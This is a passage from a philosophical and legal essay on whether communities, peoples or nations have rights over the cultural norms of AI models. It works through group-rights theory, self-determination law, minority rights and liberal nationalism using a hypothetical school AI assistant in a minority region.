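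Morauta denies that a group must hold the right even when the right is to the participatory good itself. A member of a jazz trio may have a right that the tired trumpeter turn up and play. Morauta calls this an actualization right because it is a right that the activity actually take place. More often people have a conditional right to take part if enough others choose to. A Breton speaker has a right to speak Breton with anyone who is willing, but no right that her neighbour speak it with her. Likewise, a pupil in the minority region has a right to follow the custom of family care with others who keep it, but no right that her classmates believe in it.

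Goemans (2018), in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, agrees partly with Réaume and partly with Morauta. Goemans accepts Réaume's view that an individual's interest is not enough to ground a right to the actions necessary for a participatory good to exist. But individuals can have rights to actions that add to a good that already exists. Goemans would therefore give rights to both groups and individuals, and would let minority-language groups that live among a majority go to court as groups.

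### The sceptics and what their arguments reach

Some philosophers reject group rights altogether. Jan Narveson argues that only individuals literally reason, make decisions and hold values. Hartney (1991), in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights*, defends value-individualism, the view that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value, and concludes that groups have no moral rights. He can still accept that groups exist. A language community, for example, might be more than the sum of its speakers and still matter only because of what it does for people.

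These arguments seriously challenge Jovanović's view. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in defence of group rights, they hardly affect the collective conception, which gives moral standing only to individuals. They don't refute every corporate view either. List and Pettit accept value-individualism, and infer that organised groups should have only those rights that benefit individual people. Newman points out that a media company can have a right to protect its journalists' sources because the public benefits from a free flow of information. One can accept that right without believing that the company's existence has ultimate value.

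James Griffin's scepticism about group rights is harder to dismiss because he examines claims one at a time. He argues that many supposed group rights are either not rights at all or consist of individual rights. His argument applies to both conceptions of group rights.

Preda argues against the collective conception. Sharing an interest does not give it more weight, just as an orchestra playing one note in unison makes it louder but doesn't change the note. If people's combined interests justify the duty, the duty comes first and the right follows from it, whereas Raz wanted rights to explain why people have duties. People whose interests together justify a duty also need not hold the right jointly. In a class action, it may take many people's interests to establish a breach of duty, yet each person has a separate right. Preda concludes that a true group right needs an interest belonging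 to the group itself, and notes that Raz, writing with Avishai Margalit about nations, also described group interests as irreducible to those of members.

Preda's alternative involves no group right, but it gives the same result as Raz's view when applied to the invented numbers. Suppose every citizen has a right to 50 a year of public spending on AI. The 40,000 speakers can pool 2 million and pay for their model, while the 4,000 can pool only 200,000, which is too little to pay for theirs.

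This argument works well for money and services, which people can divide, but less well for decisions. If all the region's schools must share one default, a parent cannot have a portion of that choice as she can have a portion of a budget. She can have a vote, but a vote is a right to take part in a decision that already belongs to the group. Waldron (2002), in *Taking Group Rights Carefully*, similarly argues that a majority decision is still collective, and is more than the individual decisions of the people in the majority. He adds that anyone who claims a group right must still identify a distinct community and show that its interests are important enough to bind others. Preda accepts that self-determination requires a group distinct from its members, since it includes making rules for them, and thinks that the choice theory explains such rights better than the interest theory. So even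 on a sceptic's account of group rights, an organised education board could have authority over the default.

### Which AI claims survive as individual rights?

Much of what people want from AI can be expressed as individual rights with little loss. If a model insults a user or refuses to help her because of her ethnicity, she has an individual complaint. So does a pupil who wants to switch the assistant off or choose a version with different norms. Claims to funding can become individual claims to equal shares, and a claim to use a language can become a right to use it with anyone willing. *Cultural Rights (2025)*, a handbook chapter on the philosophy of human rights, similarly holds that only a minority of cultural rights are group rights.

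Turning a group's right into one that individuals claim can still defeat its purpose. Réaume warns of this in later work on the Canadian schools, where individual parents can claim a right meant to sustain communities. Courts may lose sight of those communities because they are more used to protecting individuals. A settings page for the school assistant carries the same risk, because the assistant would keep using its default settings to advise every pupil whose family never opened the page.

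Authority over the region's default cannot be restated as an individual right. Nor can a people's power to refuse an assistant for all its schools, or to have a seat as a people when a developer revises its written norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty by imagining a nation in which only one citizen has a right that the nation govern itself. He would have a claim over his compatriots' lives that they themselves lacked. A parent with an individual right to set the region's default would likewise control the advice given to other people's children. If anyone has a right to make these decisions, it must be the community, either as a body or as members acting together.

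A claim that the custom of family care must survive does not translate either, and it is doubtful even as a group right. Réaume and Green argue that language rights exist to give speakers security, meaning a real chance to live a full life in their language without unfair pressure to abandon it. Speakers who freely give it up violate nobody's right. By the same reasoning, the minority region could object to an assistant that pushes every eldest child towards leaving home, but not to children who hear both sides fairly and then leave.

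## Does the legal right of peoples to self-determination cover AI norms?

International law already recognises that peoples, as groups, have a right to self-determination. If that right covered the norms of AI models, a people could invoke it without first winning the philosophical argument over group rights. It would have to show that it is a people in the legal sense, that the right protects what the models affect, and that the party it accuses owes it a duty and has breached that duty. The duty and the breach are much harder to show than the right's general existence might suggest.

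### The texts

Article 1(2) of the UN Charter (1945) lists friendly relations based on "equal rights and self-determination of peoples" among the UN's purposes. Natalie Jones (2024) notes in *Participation in International Governance and the Logic of Self-Determination* that this was at first an aspiration that imposed no related duties on states, and that "peoples" meant the whole populations of states.

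Decolonisation turned self-determination from an aspiration into a right. In resolution 1514 (1960), the UN General Assembly declared that all peoples may freely determine their political status and "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". In resolution 2625 (1970), it added that they may do so without external interference and that every state has a duty to respect this right.

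General Assembly resolutions do not bind states by themselves, but treaties bind the states that join them. In 1966 the Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), which open with the same article. Common Article 1 repeats the sentence from resolution 1514 and obliges the states that join to respect the right to self-determination and promote its realisation. A legal claim about AI norms would depend mainly on the article's phrase "cultural development".

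Of the two treaties, the United States has ratified only the ICCPR and China only the ICESCR. Both treaties contain the same Article 1, so it binds both countries, where most of the leading developers are based. When the United States ratified the ICCPR, it declared that the treaty's main articles would not take effect directly in its courts, so a foreign people could not sue there under Article 1 alone.

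### What the courts have decided

The Supreme Court of Canada gave an influential account of the right in 1998, when the federal government asked whether Quebec could secede unilaterally. The judges held that a people normally exercises self-determination internally, by pursuing its political, economic, social and cultural development within an existing state. External self-determination, which can include independence, is for colonies and peoples under foreign subjugation. The court left open whether it is also available to a people whose state denies it any meaningful self-government, because Quebecers were not in that position. It accepted that a people may make up just part of a state's population, but did not decide whether Quebecers are a people.

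The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered the colonial form of the right in its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands. Britain had detached the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before independence. The Court found that self-determination was by then part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, and that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. Mauritian ministers had agreed to the detachment, but they governed under British authority, and the Court concluded that their agreement did not express the free and genuine will of the people. The judges said that self-determination has a broad scope but confined their analysis to decolonisation.

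The International Court of Justice gave culture more attention in its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*, on Israel's conduct in the Occupied Palestinian Territory. The Court treated a people's freedom to pursue its economic, social and cultural development as a key element of self-determination, alongside others such as territorial integrity and control over natural resources. It also found that the Palestinians' dependence on Israel for basic goods and services impaired their right to self-determination.

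A government that relies on foreign AI could try to build on that finding, but the comparison is weak because the dependence the judges considered arose under a military occupation in which Israel controlled borders, land and movement. The judges did not suggest that relying on imports is enough to impair self-determination. They also did not define cultural development or say how much outside influence on it the law allows.

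### Does the right cover this group and this subject?

Jones traces how the right to self-determination expanded from the populations of states to colonised peoples, then to peoples under occupation and other alien domination, and finally to Indigenous peoples, whose right the UN recognised in its 2007 declaration. In the school case, the country's population as a whole is certainly a people, but the population of the minority region may not be. Lawyers distinguish the law on minorities from the law on peoples, and having its own language is not enough to make a group a people in the legal sense.

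The right's subject matter poses less difficulty. In ordinary language, a society's cultural development includes how it raises children and what the young owe their parents. Nobody drafting the Covenants was thinking of language models, but that doesn't put them outside the right's scope. In 2009 the International Court of Justice interpreted an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica navigation rights on a river "for the purposes of commerce". It held that commerce included carrying tourists, because the treaty had unlimited duration and the parties had chosen a general term whose meaning could change. A lawyer could read "cultural development" in the same way.

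Article 1 protects a people's freedom to *pursue* its cultural development, but does not promise that its culture will stay the same or that foreign ideas will stay out. If carrying foreign norms were enough to infringe the right, most imported films and many imported textbooks would infringe it. The claimant therefore has to show that the assistant takes away some of the people's freedom to decide, which raises the questions of whether the right has been breached and who is responsible.

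### A foreign company is not a state

Article 1 places its duties on states. A developer in California is not a party to the Covenants, and no international human rights court can hear a case against it.

A state can be responsible for what a company does, but only in limited circumstances. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, set these out in 2001. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or if the company was exercising governmental powers that the state had given it. An ordinary decision about post-training meets none of these conditions. But if a government ordered its developers to build particular norms into exported assistants, the order would itself be an act of the state.

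The importing state is easier to hold responsible. Human rights law requires a state to protect people under its jurisdiction from abuse by companies. In 2001, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Nigeria had violated the rights of the Ogoni people, partly by failing to protect them from oil companies. In the school case, the ministry itself chose the assistant and put it in every classroom, which goes further than failing to regulate. If the minority is a people, its best legal claim is therefore against its own government, for making that choice without the region's participation. That would be a claim to internal self-determination, which the government could satisfy through a regional education board.

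Whether the developer's home state must also act is disputed. In 2017 the UN committee that monitors the ICESCR interpreted it as requiring states to stop companies they can control from infringing Covenant rights abroad. The committee's interpretations are influential but do not bind states, and the United States has not ratified the Covenant. According to the official commentary to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, human rights law generally allows states to regulate their companies' conduct abroad but does not require them to.

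The Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, come closest to giving developers responsibilities of their own. Under them, every company should respect the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights, which includes both Covenants and therefore Article 1. A company should look for harm it might cause, consult the groups it might affect and act on what it learns, a process known as human rights due diligence. A developer that took this seriously would ask communities like the minority region about its assistant's family advice before selling the assistant to their schools, but the region would have no power to decide.

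Even the hearing depends on the company's goodwill. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, observe that the Guiding Principles rely on voluntary compliance, carry few sanctions for violations, and are too general to guide an AI company's decisions. The High Commissioner's report of June 2026 also centres on due diligence and clarifies what states must do at every stage of an AI system's life, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). A state that made due diligence compulsory for developers would reduce the reliance on voluntary compliance.

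### When would influence become a breach?

The most obvious defence is that nobody forced the country to buy the assistant. The related rule against intervention in international law forbids one state from coercing another on matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice included the choice of a cultural system among these matters. The court also treated coercion as essential to the offence, and selling a popular product does not coerce the buyer.

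It would be different if the developer's government threatened tariffs to stop the country from regulating what assistants tell children. A state would then be using a threat to put pressure on a cultural choice. Even so, the country might lose. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had ended economic aid, cut its sugar imports from Nicaragua by 90% and imposed a trade embargo, and the Court did not regard these measures as breaching the rule against intervention.

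Some lawyers think that self-determination protects a people against more than coercion. Jens Ohlin argued in 2017 that Russian interference in the 2016 American election was better understood as a violation of the American people's self-determination than as unlawful intervention, because it distorted a choice that belonged to them. Resolution 2625 supports this approach by mentioning "external interference". But Ohlin's case involved a foreign state covertly trying to influence a vote. A model that advises millions of people in separate conversations does not distort any single collective decision, and its developer may not aim to change what a nation believes.

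The Chagos opinion suggests another reply. The Court did not accept the Mauritian ministers' agreement at face value, and asked whether the people's will had been free and genuine. One could ask the same question about a small country that can choose only between a few foreign assistants and none. Google's refusal to let American schools keep its search engine without its AI tools shows that a buyer's choice can be narrow even in a rich country. However, the Mauritian ministers were negotiating with the power that governed them, whereas a dominant supplier has only bargaining power over its customers.

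A claimant would also face a problem of proof, because nobody has yet shown that AI advice lastingly changes a community's beliefs. The claimant could instead argue that the breach occurs when a people loses the power to decide, whether or not its culture changes afterwards. That is a coherent reading of "freely pursue", but no international court or UN treaty committee has decided whether an AI model's norms can violate a people's right of self-determination.

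### A voice in decisions made elsewhere

Jones makes the most developed argument for extending the right to self-determination beyond a people's own territory. Jones writes about Indigenous peoples and the international bodies whose rules affect them, and does not mention AI companies.

Decolonisation gave a remedy to peoples under colonial rule, and the 2007 declaration gave one to the Indigenous peoples whom decolonisation had left out. Jones argues that in each case a people was in a relationship of domination, subjugation or exploitation, and states eventually developed a rule to repair it. Independence was therefore a remedy for one kind of violation and not the whole content of the right. By this reasoning, a new relationship of the same kind would require a new remedy.

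Jones finds such a relationship between Indigenous peoples and international organisations, or groups of states acting together. In the 1980s the European Economic Community banned imports of products made from seal pups. The directive's preamble described traditional Inuit hunting as legitimate, and its drafters apparently expected no harm to Indigenous peoples. But the European market for seal fur collapsed, and the Inuit economy lost much of the cash income it relied on. An exception for Inuit hunting came too late to revive the market. Many of the Inuit affected lived in Canada and had no vote in Europe.

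Jones argues that Indigenous peoples should have a right to participate in international decisions that concern their self-determination. One might object that the Inuit should work through their national government, and critics complain that a separate international voice gives a people "two bites of the apple", one at home and another abroad. Jones replies that a state's interests often conflict with those of an Indigenous people within it, that governments usually conduct foreign policy with little legislative control, and that peoples such as the Sámi live across several states. Taking part through non-governmental organisations does not solve the problem either, because organisations from richer countries dominate that system and a people that governs itself may be unwilling to register as "non-governmental".

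The seal ban resembles the school assistant in that people far away made a rule for their own reasons, without hostile intent, and it changed the options of a community that had no part in making it. Askell and colleagues remark that a model's decisions are like policies, which makes the comparison closer. Jones also allows that new actors could create the kind of relationship that calls for a remedy, and companies could be among them.

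But the argument as it stands depends on public authority. International organisations set standards that states then apply, and the Inuit could not opt out of European trade law. A school authority can decline to use an AI assistant, at least formally. A developer's norms look more like public authority where a few models dominate and public services depend on them, and less so where buyers have good alternatives. Jones also recognises that showing a gap in the law does not establish a right to fill it. The proposed right still needs a basis in a treaty or in custom, and a right against AI developers has even less basis in either.

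### The right to development

Some of the legal gaps are smaller under the right to development, which the General Assembly declared in 1986 with only the United States voting against. It entitles "every human person and all peoples" to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. But Kriebitz and colleagues report that some Western states are reluctant to accept it as binding customary law.

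The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) is a binding treaty, and its Article 22 gives all peoples a right to economic, social and cultural development with due regard to their freedom and identity. Article 20 entitles peoples to other states' help in their liberation struggle against foreign domination, "be it political, economic or cultural". In 2009 the African Commission found that Kenya had violated the Endorois people's right to development when it evicted them from their land around Lake Bogoria for a game reserve without letting them participate effectively. The African Court also found a violation of Article 22 in 2017, in a case about the Ogiek people of Kenya's Mau Forest.

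If the school case took place in an African country, the minority would therefore have a more promising argument, that the ministry had made a decision about the minority's cultural development without its participation. But eviction from ancestral land is far more serious than a school contract, and the claim would still be against the African government, not the foreign developer.

The Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, a group of experts that advises the Human Rights Council, has prepared a study of AI, cultural rights and the right to development. According to *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI* (AI Ethics Lab, Rutgers, 2026), the group's chair, Klentiana Mahmutaj, wrote the draft, and invited experts responded to it in New York in April 2026. The Human Rights Council (2026) put the study on its agenda for 14 September. Such a study advises states but does not bind them.

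The Mechanism introduced the language of self-determination into the discussion when its call for evidence asked about AI's long-term effect on "cultural self-determination". One reply, IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice's *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025), defines this as a people's right to shape its way of life through its choices about science and technology, as well as to preserve an inherited identity. This definition fits the idea that a people may decide to change its customs, and it would cover the choice of a school assistant. But it is two advocacy groups' proposal for how to read the law.

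Kriebitz and colleagues argue for reform on the grounds that communities have a legitimate interest in deciding how AI systems represent their traditions and collective knowledge. They point out that harm to a culture may come from many systems acting together, so that no single developer is clearly responsible. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, which is open to countries outside Europe, does not explicitly recognise collective rights. Kriebitz and Corrigan helped draft an alternative, the Munich Convention. It would require states to consider cultural context when AI crosses borders and to ensure that Indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities take part in deciding how AI represents them.

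Their call for a new binding treaty implies that existing law does not cover AI norms. They also raise two problems with reading it that way. First, a right to development includes access to useful technology, so a government that keeps an assistant out of its schools to protect its culture may be holding its pupils back. Second, a state that ties national identity closely to one culture could use AI regulation to repress people who do not share that culture, in which case the minority region might lose more to its own government than to the foreign developer.

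States have so far shown little interest in the collective approach. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. According to the legal scholar Yuval Shany's summary in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* (2026), the resolution expresses concern about cultural diversity and languages with little digital text, but self-determination is not among the rights Shany lists as at risk.

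### The individual routes

People who cannot rely on self-determination may be able to use an individual right. Under Article 27 of the ICCPR, states may not deny members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture, practise their religion or use their language with others in their group. Claimants need not belong to a people in the legal sense. The Human Rights Committee hears individual complaints under the ICCPR, but not complaints about self-determination under Article 1. When the Lubicon Lake Band complained that Canada had violated its self-determination by allowing oil and gas development on its land, the Committee examined the case under Article 27 and in 1990 found a violation.

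IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice go further, claiming that AI output violates Article 27 if it misrepresents or marginalises minority cultures. The case law doesn't support such a general claim. In 1994 the Committee rejected a complaint by Sámi reindeer herders in Finland about a stone quarry, because a measure with a limited effect on a minority's way of life does not necessarily deny its members their culture. A few biased answers would probably have too little effect to violate Article 27, but a compulsory school assistant that steadily discouraged a minority's language or customs might do so, especially since the Committee holds that states must also protect minorities from private parties.

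Article 15 of the ICESCR gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life and to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. *A Day Late and a Dollar Short* (Hubert 2026) argues that the right to science also includes a say in what technology is for, and that states must inform the public and seek its views before a technology with serious consequences spreads widely. It adds that by the time a town votes on a data centre, companies have long since settled the most important questions. On this argument, the ministry or its government should have consulted people before the assistant reached the schools.

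This would be a real gain, and it avoids any dispute over which groups count as peoples. But it belongs to each citizen equally, so in a national consultation the minority's members could explain why an eldest child's duty matters to them and still be outvoted by the majority. This problem led Jones to argue for a separate right of peoples to participate.

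## May a nation protect its public culture from imported AI norms?

Existing law gives a people little control over the norms of AI models, but liberal nationalists offer a moral case for changing the law. They accept the usual liberal freedoms and argue that people need a secure national culture to make good use of them. A nation's public culture is the language, institutions, references and norms that its members share in public life.

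### The argument in steps

Most of the argument comes from four works from the 1990s, none of which concerns AI. In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) begin with "encompassing groups", whose common culture covers many important parts of life and shapes the tastes and expectations of children who grow up in it. Members recognise each other as members and regard membership as part of who they are. Membership does not depend on achievement, and the group is too large for all its members to know each other. Nations and some religious groups usually fit this description, but the novel-reading public does not. Margalit and Raz argue that people have fewer options when such a culture decays, and that their self-respect suffers when others despise it.

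In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka connects culture with freedom. What he calls a societal culture offers its members "meaningful ways of life across the full range of human activities" and operates through common institutions. It gives them a context of choice by supplying options and helping them understand those options. The girl with the university offer can weigh a career against her parents' care only because she has learned what each means.

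Yael Tamir's *Liberal Nationalism* (1993) adds that people are better able to lead satisfying lives and win others' respect if they can see themselves as active members of a worthy community. This requires a shared public space as well as private freedom. In *On Nationality* (1995), the political theorist David Miller argues that private effort may not sustain a national culture, because preserving it is a coordination problem and the culture can decay even when nobody intends it to.

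Lee, in *The Identity Argument for National Self-Determination*, sets out the steps that arguments of this kind share. They normally end in a nation's claim to a state of its own. Adapted to AI, the argument runs:

1. People need a culture that offers them worthwhile options and lets them make sense of those options.
2. For most people, a nation's public culture does this, and their self-respect depends partly on its standing.
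3. A public culture can decay although nobody wants it to, and individuals acting separately cannot prevent this.
4. A nation's members therefore have a claim to shared institutions through which they can maintain and change their culture, as long as they respect the basic rights of everyone affected.
5. AI assistants now do part of the work of those institutions.
6. A nation's members therefore have a claim to a say over the norms of those assistants.

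Lee accepts that national identity deserves institutional protection, but denies that an important interest justifies a right to the best possible protection. Adequate protection may be enough, and a nation that cannot have its own state may still protect its culture through special representation or self-government within a larger state. By the same reasoning, a nation might have adequate protection if it controlled the AI assistants in its schools, even if controlling every assistant in the country would protect its culture better.

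Margalit and Raz also set aside complaints about the economic dominance of multinational companies, though they think their conclusions bear on such complaints. Applying their argument to an AI developer therefore extends it beyond what they defended.

### Do assistants do the work of schools, broadcasters and dictionaries?

States have long built national languages. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, an essay for AlgorithmWatch, notes that much of Central Europe had to create its dictionaries from scratch. Scholars completed the Estonian etymological dictionary only in 2013 and the Slovak one in 2016. Developers now use dictionaries and large collections of text to train language models, and governments are funding these resources on a new scale. Slovakia has spent about €30,000 a year on its national text collection since 2002. Estonia now invests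 close to €1 million a year in such resources and Lithuania almost €10 million, and in 2022 Spain committed €1 billion over five years. In January 2026, Serbia's head of e-government announced a national language model and presented it as an instrument of state sovereignty.

This spending shows that governments believe language models matter to nationhood, but that belief is not strong evidence that the models do. Governments also have other motives. According to Kayser-Bril, Spain openly aims to dominate AI services in Latin America, so one nation's cultural policy may lead other nations to import its norms.

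Zuckerman (2025) states the worry more broadly in *Gramsci's Nightmare*. The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, writing in one of Mussolini's prisons, argued that an unjust social order survives partly because schools, newspapers and churches make it seem like common sense. Gramsci called this cultural hegemony, and Zuckerman argues that AI automates it. Models repeat the values of the people who wrote most of the early web, and the models' answers then become training text for later models.

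Zuckerman also thinks these values are hard to remove, and cites Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. Musk's staff kept rewriting its standing instructions to stop it from contradicting him, and in May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Zuckerman infers that subtler methods had failed. The lecture gives no figures on how much people use assistants in place of teachers, newspapers or priests.

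The comparison with schools is the closest. An assistant that explains a history lesson and advises a pupil about leaving home does some of a teacher's work, and the ministry in the school case installed it for that purpose. The comparison with broadcasting is weaker because an assistant answers each person privately, whereas millions of people see the same programme on a national channel and can discuss it the next day. Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, describes how shared media and institutions help create a common vocabulary of stories, references and landmarks. If people replace television with assistants, they may lose some of that vocabulary, and national control over the assistants' norms would not restore it.

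Patten also offers a way to judge which culture controls an institution that shapes young people. A culture controls a school if most of the school's teachers and decision-makers belong to that culture, or if a significant number of its pupils come from families that do. A school with local teachers and local children therefore remains under local control even if it uses a foreign AI assistant. The assistant would have to take over much more of the teaching before the community lost control of the school.

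Premise 5 is therefore sound for assistants that schools use in teaching, but only plausible for those that adults choose for themselves. Experiments have shown that AI suggestions change how people write, but not that they weaken a community's beliefs.

### Can people live well from many cultures?

In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, Jeremy Waldron (1992) attacks the idea that people need a culture of their own. He draws on the novelist Salman Rushdie's picture of the modern self as a mixture, and imagines a San Franciscan of Irish descent who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, follows Ukrainian politics and practises Buddhist meditation. Each of these activities gets its meaning from some culture, but they need not all get it from the same one. The girl in the school case might likewise take her idea of a career from foreign films and her sense of duty from her grandmother,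 with the assistant as one more source.

Kymlicka replies that people can use cultural materials only if these have become part of a shared vocabulary, which rests on a common language and practices. Patten finds this unconvincing because people from very different cultures have fruitful conversations with little in common. Perry (2014), in *Autonomy, Culture and Nationality in Will Kymlicka’s Liberal Multiculturalism*, also disagrees with Kymlicka, arguing that people belong to several groups at once and that different groups can provide the context for different choices. Perry adds that if a societal culture must already have its own institutions, Kymlicka's definition may exclude the minorities who have suffered most, because states have denied them their own schools and governments.

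A nationalist can point out that Waldron's San Franciscan chose a mixture of cultures, whereas pupils do not choose the assistant in their classroom. Margalit and Raz describe changing cultures as slow, painful and rarely complete, and speakers of a small language face that burden far more often than English speakers do.

A cosmopolitan also needs a variety of cultures to draw on. If Chinese and American models both answer moral questions much as Americans do, as Haslett and colleagues found, assistants may reduce that variety. This is a reason to want assistants with different norms, but not to let each nation control its own. In *Are Cultural Rights Human Rights?*, Metcalfe (2000) argues that people's real interest is in culture generally, for the worthwhile goals and options it provides, rather than in one particular culture. On that view, a school that offered only the nation's norms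 would be no better than one that offered only a foreign developer's.

Waldron's objection therefore seriously weakens the first two premises. People need some cultural context, but it need not be a national one. The objection still allows the weaker claim that many people have in fact built their lives around a national culture and would find losing it hard.

### Is a changed culture a lost one?

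Kymlicka limits what a nation may complain about. He distinguishes a culture's survival from its character at a given time, and thinks it right for its members' choices to change its character. During Quebec's Quiet Revolution in the 1950s and 1960s, the Catholic Church lost much of its hold on schools, families and politics. Quebec's culture survived, although some Catholics must have felt that they had lost theirs. If young people in the minority region stop believing that an eldest child must care for her parents, that may be the same kind of change, in which case nobody has wronged the region.

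The natural reply is that the assistant's norms come from outsiders, and Kymlicka agrees that outsiders' choices differ from members' own when they threaten a culture's survival. But Patten shows that whether members chose a change is a poor test of whether their culture survives it. His example is Misael, a member of the Machiguenga people of the Peruvian Amazon. Misael was renowned for his skill with a bow, yet he moved his family to a river port where that skill was worth little, because the school there was better. His children would grow up among Spanish speakers. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear through its members' own choices.

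Patten proposes control as a better test. A culture continues as long as its existing members control how the next generation grows up, even if that generation ends up with very different beliefs. Quebecers ran the institutions that raised their children before and after the Quiet Revolution, whereas Misael's children came under institutions that other people ran.

This gives the nationalist a complaint that does not depend on preserving customs. The region could object that a distant company now partly controls how its children are raised, even if the assistant praises family duty. But Misael's case also shows that a culture can disappear without anyone having acted unjustly, so the nationalist must still explain why the loss of control was wrong and who is responsible for it.

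In *Immigration and the significance of culture*, Scheffler (2009) doubts that culture as such has any claim to preservation, and denies that either immigrants or host societies have a general right to prevent cultural change. People keep a tradition alive by extending it creatively, and for that they need the ordinary liberties, opportunities and economic resources that a just society gives everyone. The school case shows the appeal of this view. Parents in the region think their daughter owes them care because it is right, not because the belief is part of their culture, and they can say so to her, to their neighbours and in print.

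In *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, Jeffers (2015) answers both Waldron and Scheffler by arguing that it is praiseworthy, not just permissible, for people to keep up a culture so that their group will continue to exist. That gives members a good reason to make the effort, but it does not by itself oblige a ministry or a developer to help them.

A narrower and better reply is that individual liberties give no one authority over an assistant that every school uses, so a community that wants to adapt its traditions in its schools needs some power to act together. A liberal can accept this without believing that the traditions have a right to survive.

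### What if citizens choose the foreign assistant?

A writer for Econlib, an economics website, rejects a right to one's culture because "culture is… other people". On this view, culture consists of whom other people marry, how they raise their children and which films they watch, and nobody has a right to control those decisions. If most citizens prefer a foreign AI assistant, their preference is arguably part of the national culture that nationalists want to protect.

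Margalit and Raz's account partly supports this objection. They say the right to self-determination settles who decides, so a group's choice is binding even if it is mistaken. A nation that debated the matter and voted for the foreign assistant would have exercised its right. The nationalist replies that millions of separate purchases are not a vote and can add up to a result nobody wanted.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that 1,000 families can switch from a local assistant to a better foreign one, and that each family gains 10 by switching. Each switch also weakens the custom of family care slightly, which costs every family 0.02. A family that switches alone comes out 9.98 ahead. If all of them switch, each gains 10 but loses 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, so every family ends up 10 worse off. Holding out doesn't help, because a family that refuses to switch still bears the cost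 of the other 999 switches. For $n$ families, with a gain of $b$ from switching and a cost to every family of $c$ per switch, the problem arises when

$$c < b < nc.$$

But families could make the same purchases if each switch caused every family a loss of only 0.005. The total loss would then be 5, every family would be better off after switching, and the government would have nothing to correct. The government could not use sales figures to tell the two cases apart. In the example, every family also has the same stake in the custom, whereas an eldest daughter may gain from its decline while her parents lose.

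A vote would be better evidence than purchases, since a family might buy the foreign assistant for itself and still vote for a rule that restrained everyone. Asking people what their community expects would not be enough, because Yao and colleagues found that people's own values often differ from those expectations. Without evidence that citizens would support a common rule, a government that cites a collective action problem may just be overruling their tastes.

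The school assistant does not raise this problem, because the ministry chose it for all the families. The dispute is about who should have made that choice.

### Which measures could a liberal accept?

A liberal will prefer measures that leave people free to use the assistant they want, and will ask why the government is acting. Margalit and Raz argue that a group may exercise self-determination only for the sake of its prosperity and self-respect. They say Katanga, a province of Congo, could not invoke the right in order to keep its uranium mines for itself. Similarly, a government could not use this argument to shelter a favoured AI company or to silence criticism of its leaders.

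Public funding is the easiest measure to accept because it takes no product away from anyone, though it does cost taxpayers money. A state can pay for text collections, tests of how well assistants understand local norms, or an assistant of its own. Some liberals object that a state which promotes one culture treats citizens outside it as lesser members, so minorities should receive a fair share of the funding.

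A nation could also set standards for the assistants used in schools and state services. The state cannot be neutral here, because any assistant it buys follows some norms. Adults remain free to use other assistants elsewhere, but pupils are a captive audience, so a standard that requires accurate and fair treatment of local norms is much easier to defend than one that requires the assistant to promote them.

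Labelling places a duty on private companies but leaves every product on sale. It may achieve little, since the chart of values that Gao and colleagues tested seemed mainly to make people more cautious in general. A single label could also mislead, because a model's norms can shift with its role and the subject.

Quotas are harder to justify because they limit what companies may offer or what customers can easily find. They also fit AI badly, since an assistant has no schedule of items to count, as a radio station has songs. A government could instead require phone makers to offer a domestic assistant, or public bodies to buy a certain share of domestic ones. Either rule would favour models by where companies built them, which is a poor guide to their norms.

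Bans are the hardest measures to accept. Miller, in *Immigration: The Case for Limits*, distinguishes basic freedoms, which people should have as a right, from bare freedoms, such as the freedom to buy an Aston Martin. Access to one brand of AI assistant looks like a bare freedom if similar products are available. Access to foreign ideas is a basic freedom, so a ban on all foreign assistants, or on one assistant because of its opinions, would need a far stronger justification than cultural protection. A state should still have a good reason before it restricts even a bare freedom.

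In the school case, a liberal could support public money for testing the assistant's family advice and a standard for what it tells pupils. The region has a good claim to set that standard in its own schools. Its people can use the nationalist argument against the ministry just as the ministry can use it against the developer, and states have often built a national culture by weakening minority cultures. Margalit and Raz give the right to decide on independence only to a group that forms a substantial majority in its territory. If the minority forms such a majority in the region, it would meet that condition, and setting a school standard is a much smaller power than deciding on independence.

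The argument also limits what the region may require. If a culture deserves protection because it helps people choose, the region cannot use that protection to hide a choice from them. The regional board could have the assistant explain why so many people believe an eldest child should stay, ask who else could look after the parents, and describe what the girl would gain at university, but it could not have the assistant conceal the offer's advantages or tell her that leaving is shameful.

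A label could show families which norms the assistant follows. A quota would add nothing, since the schools use only one product. The board could also keep the assistant out of lessons. Forbidding the girl to consult a foreign assistant at home would be much harder to defend, because she may want advice that isn't shaped by her neighbours' expectations.

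## Are the UNESCO cultural diversity convention and the cultural exception precedents for AI?

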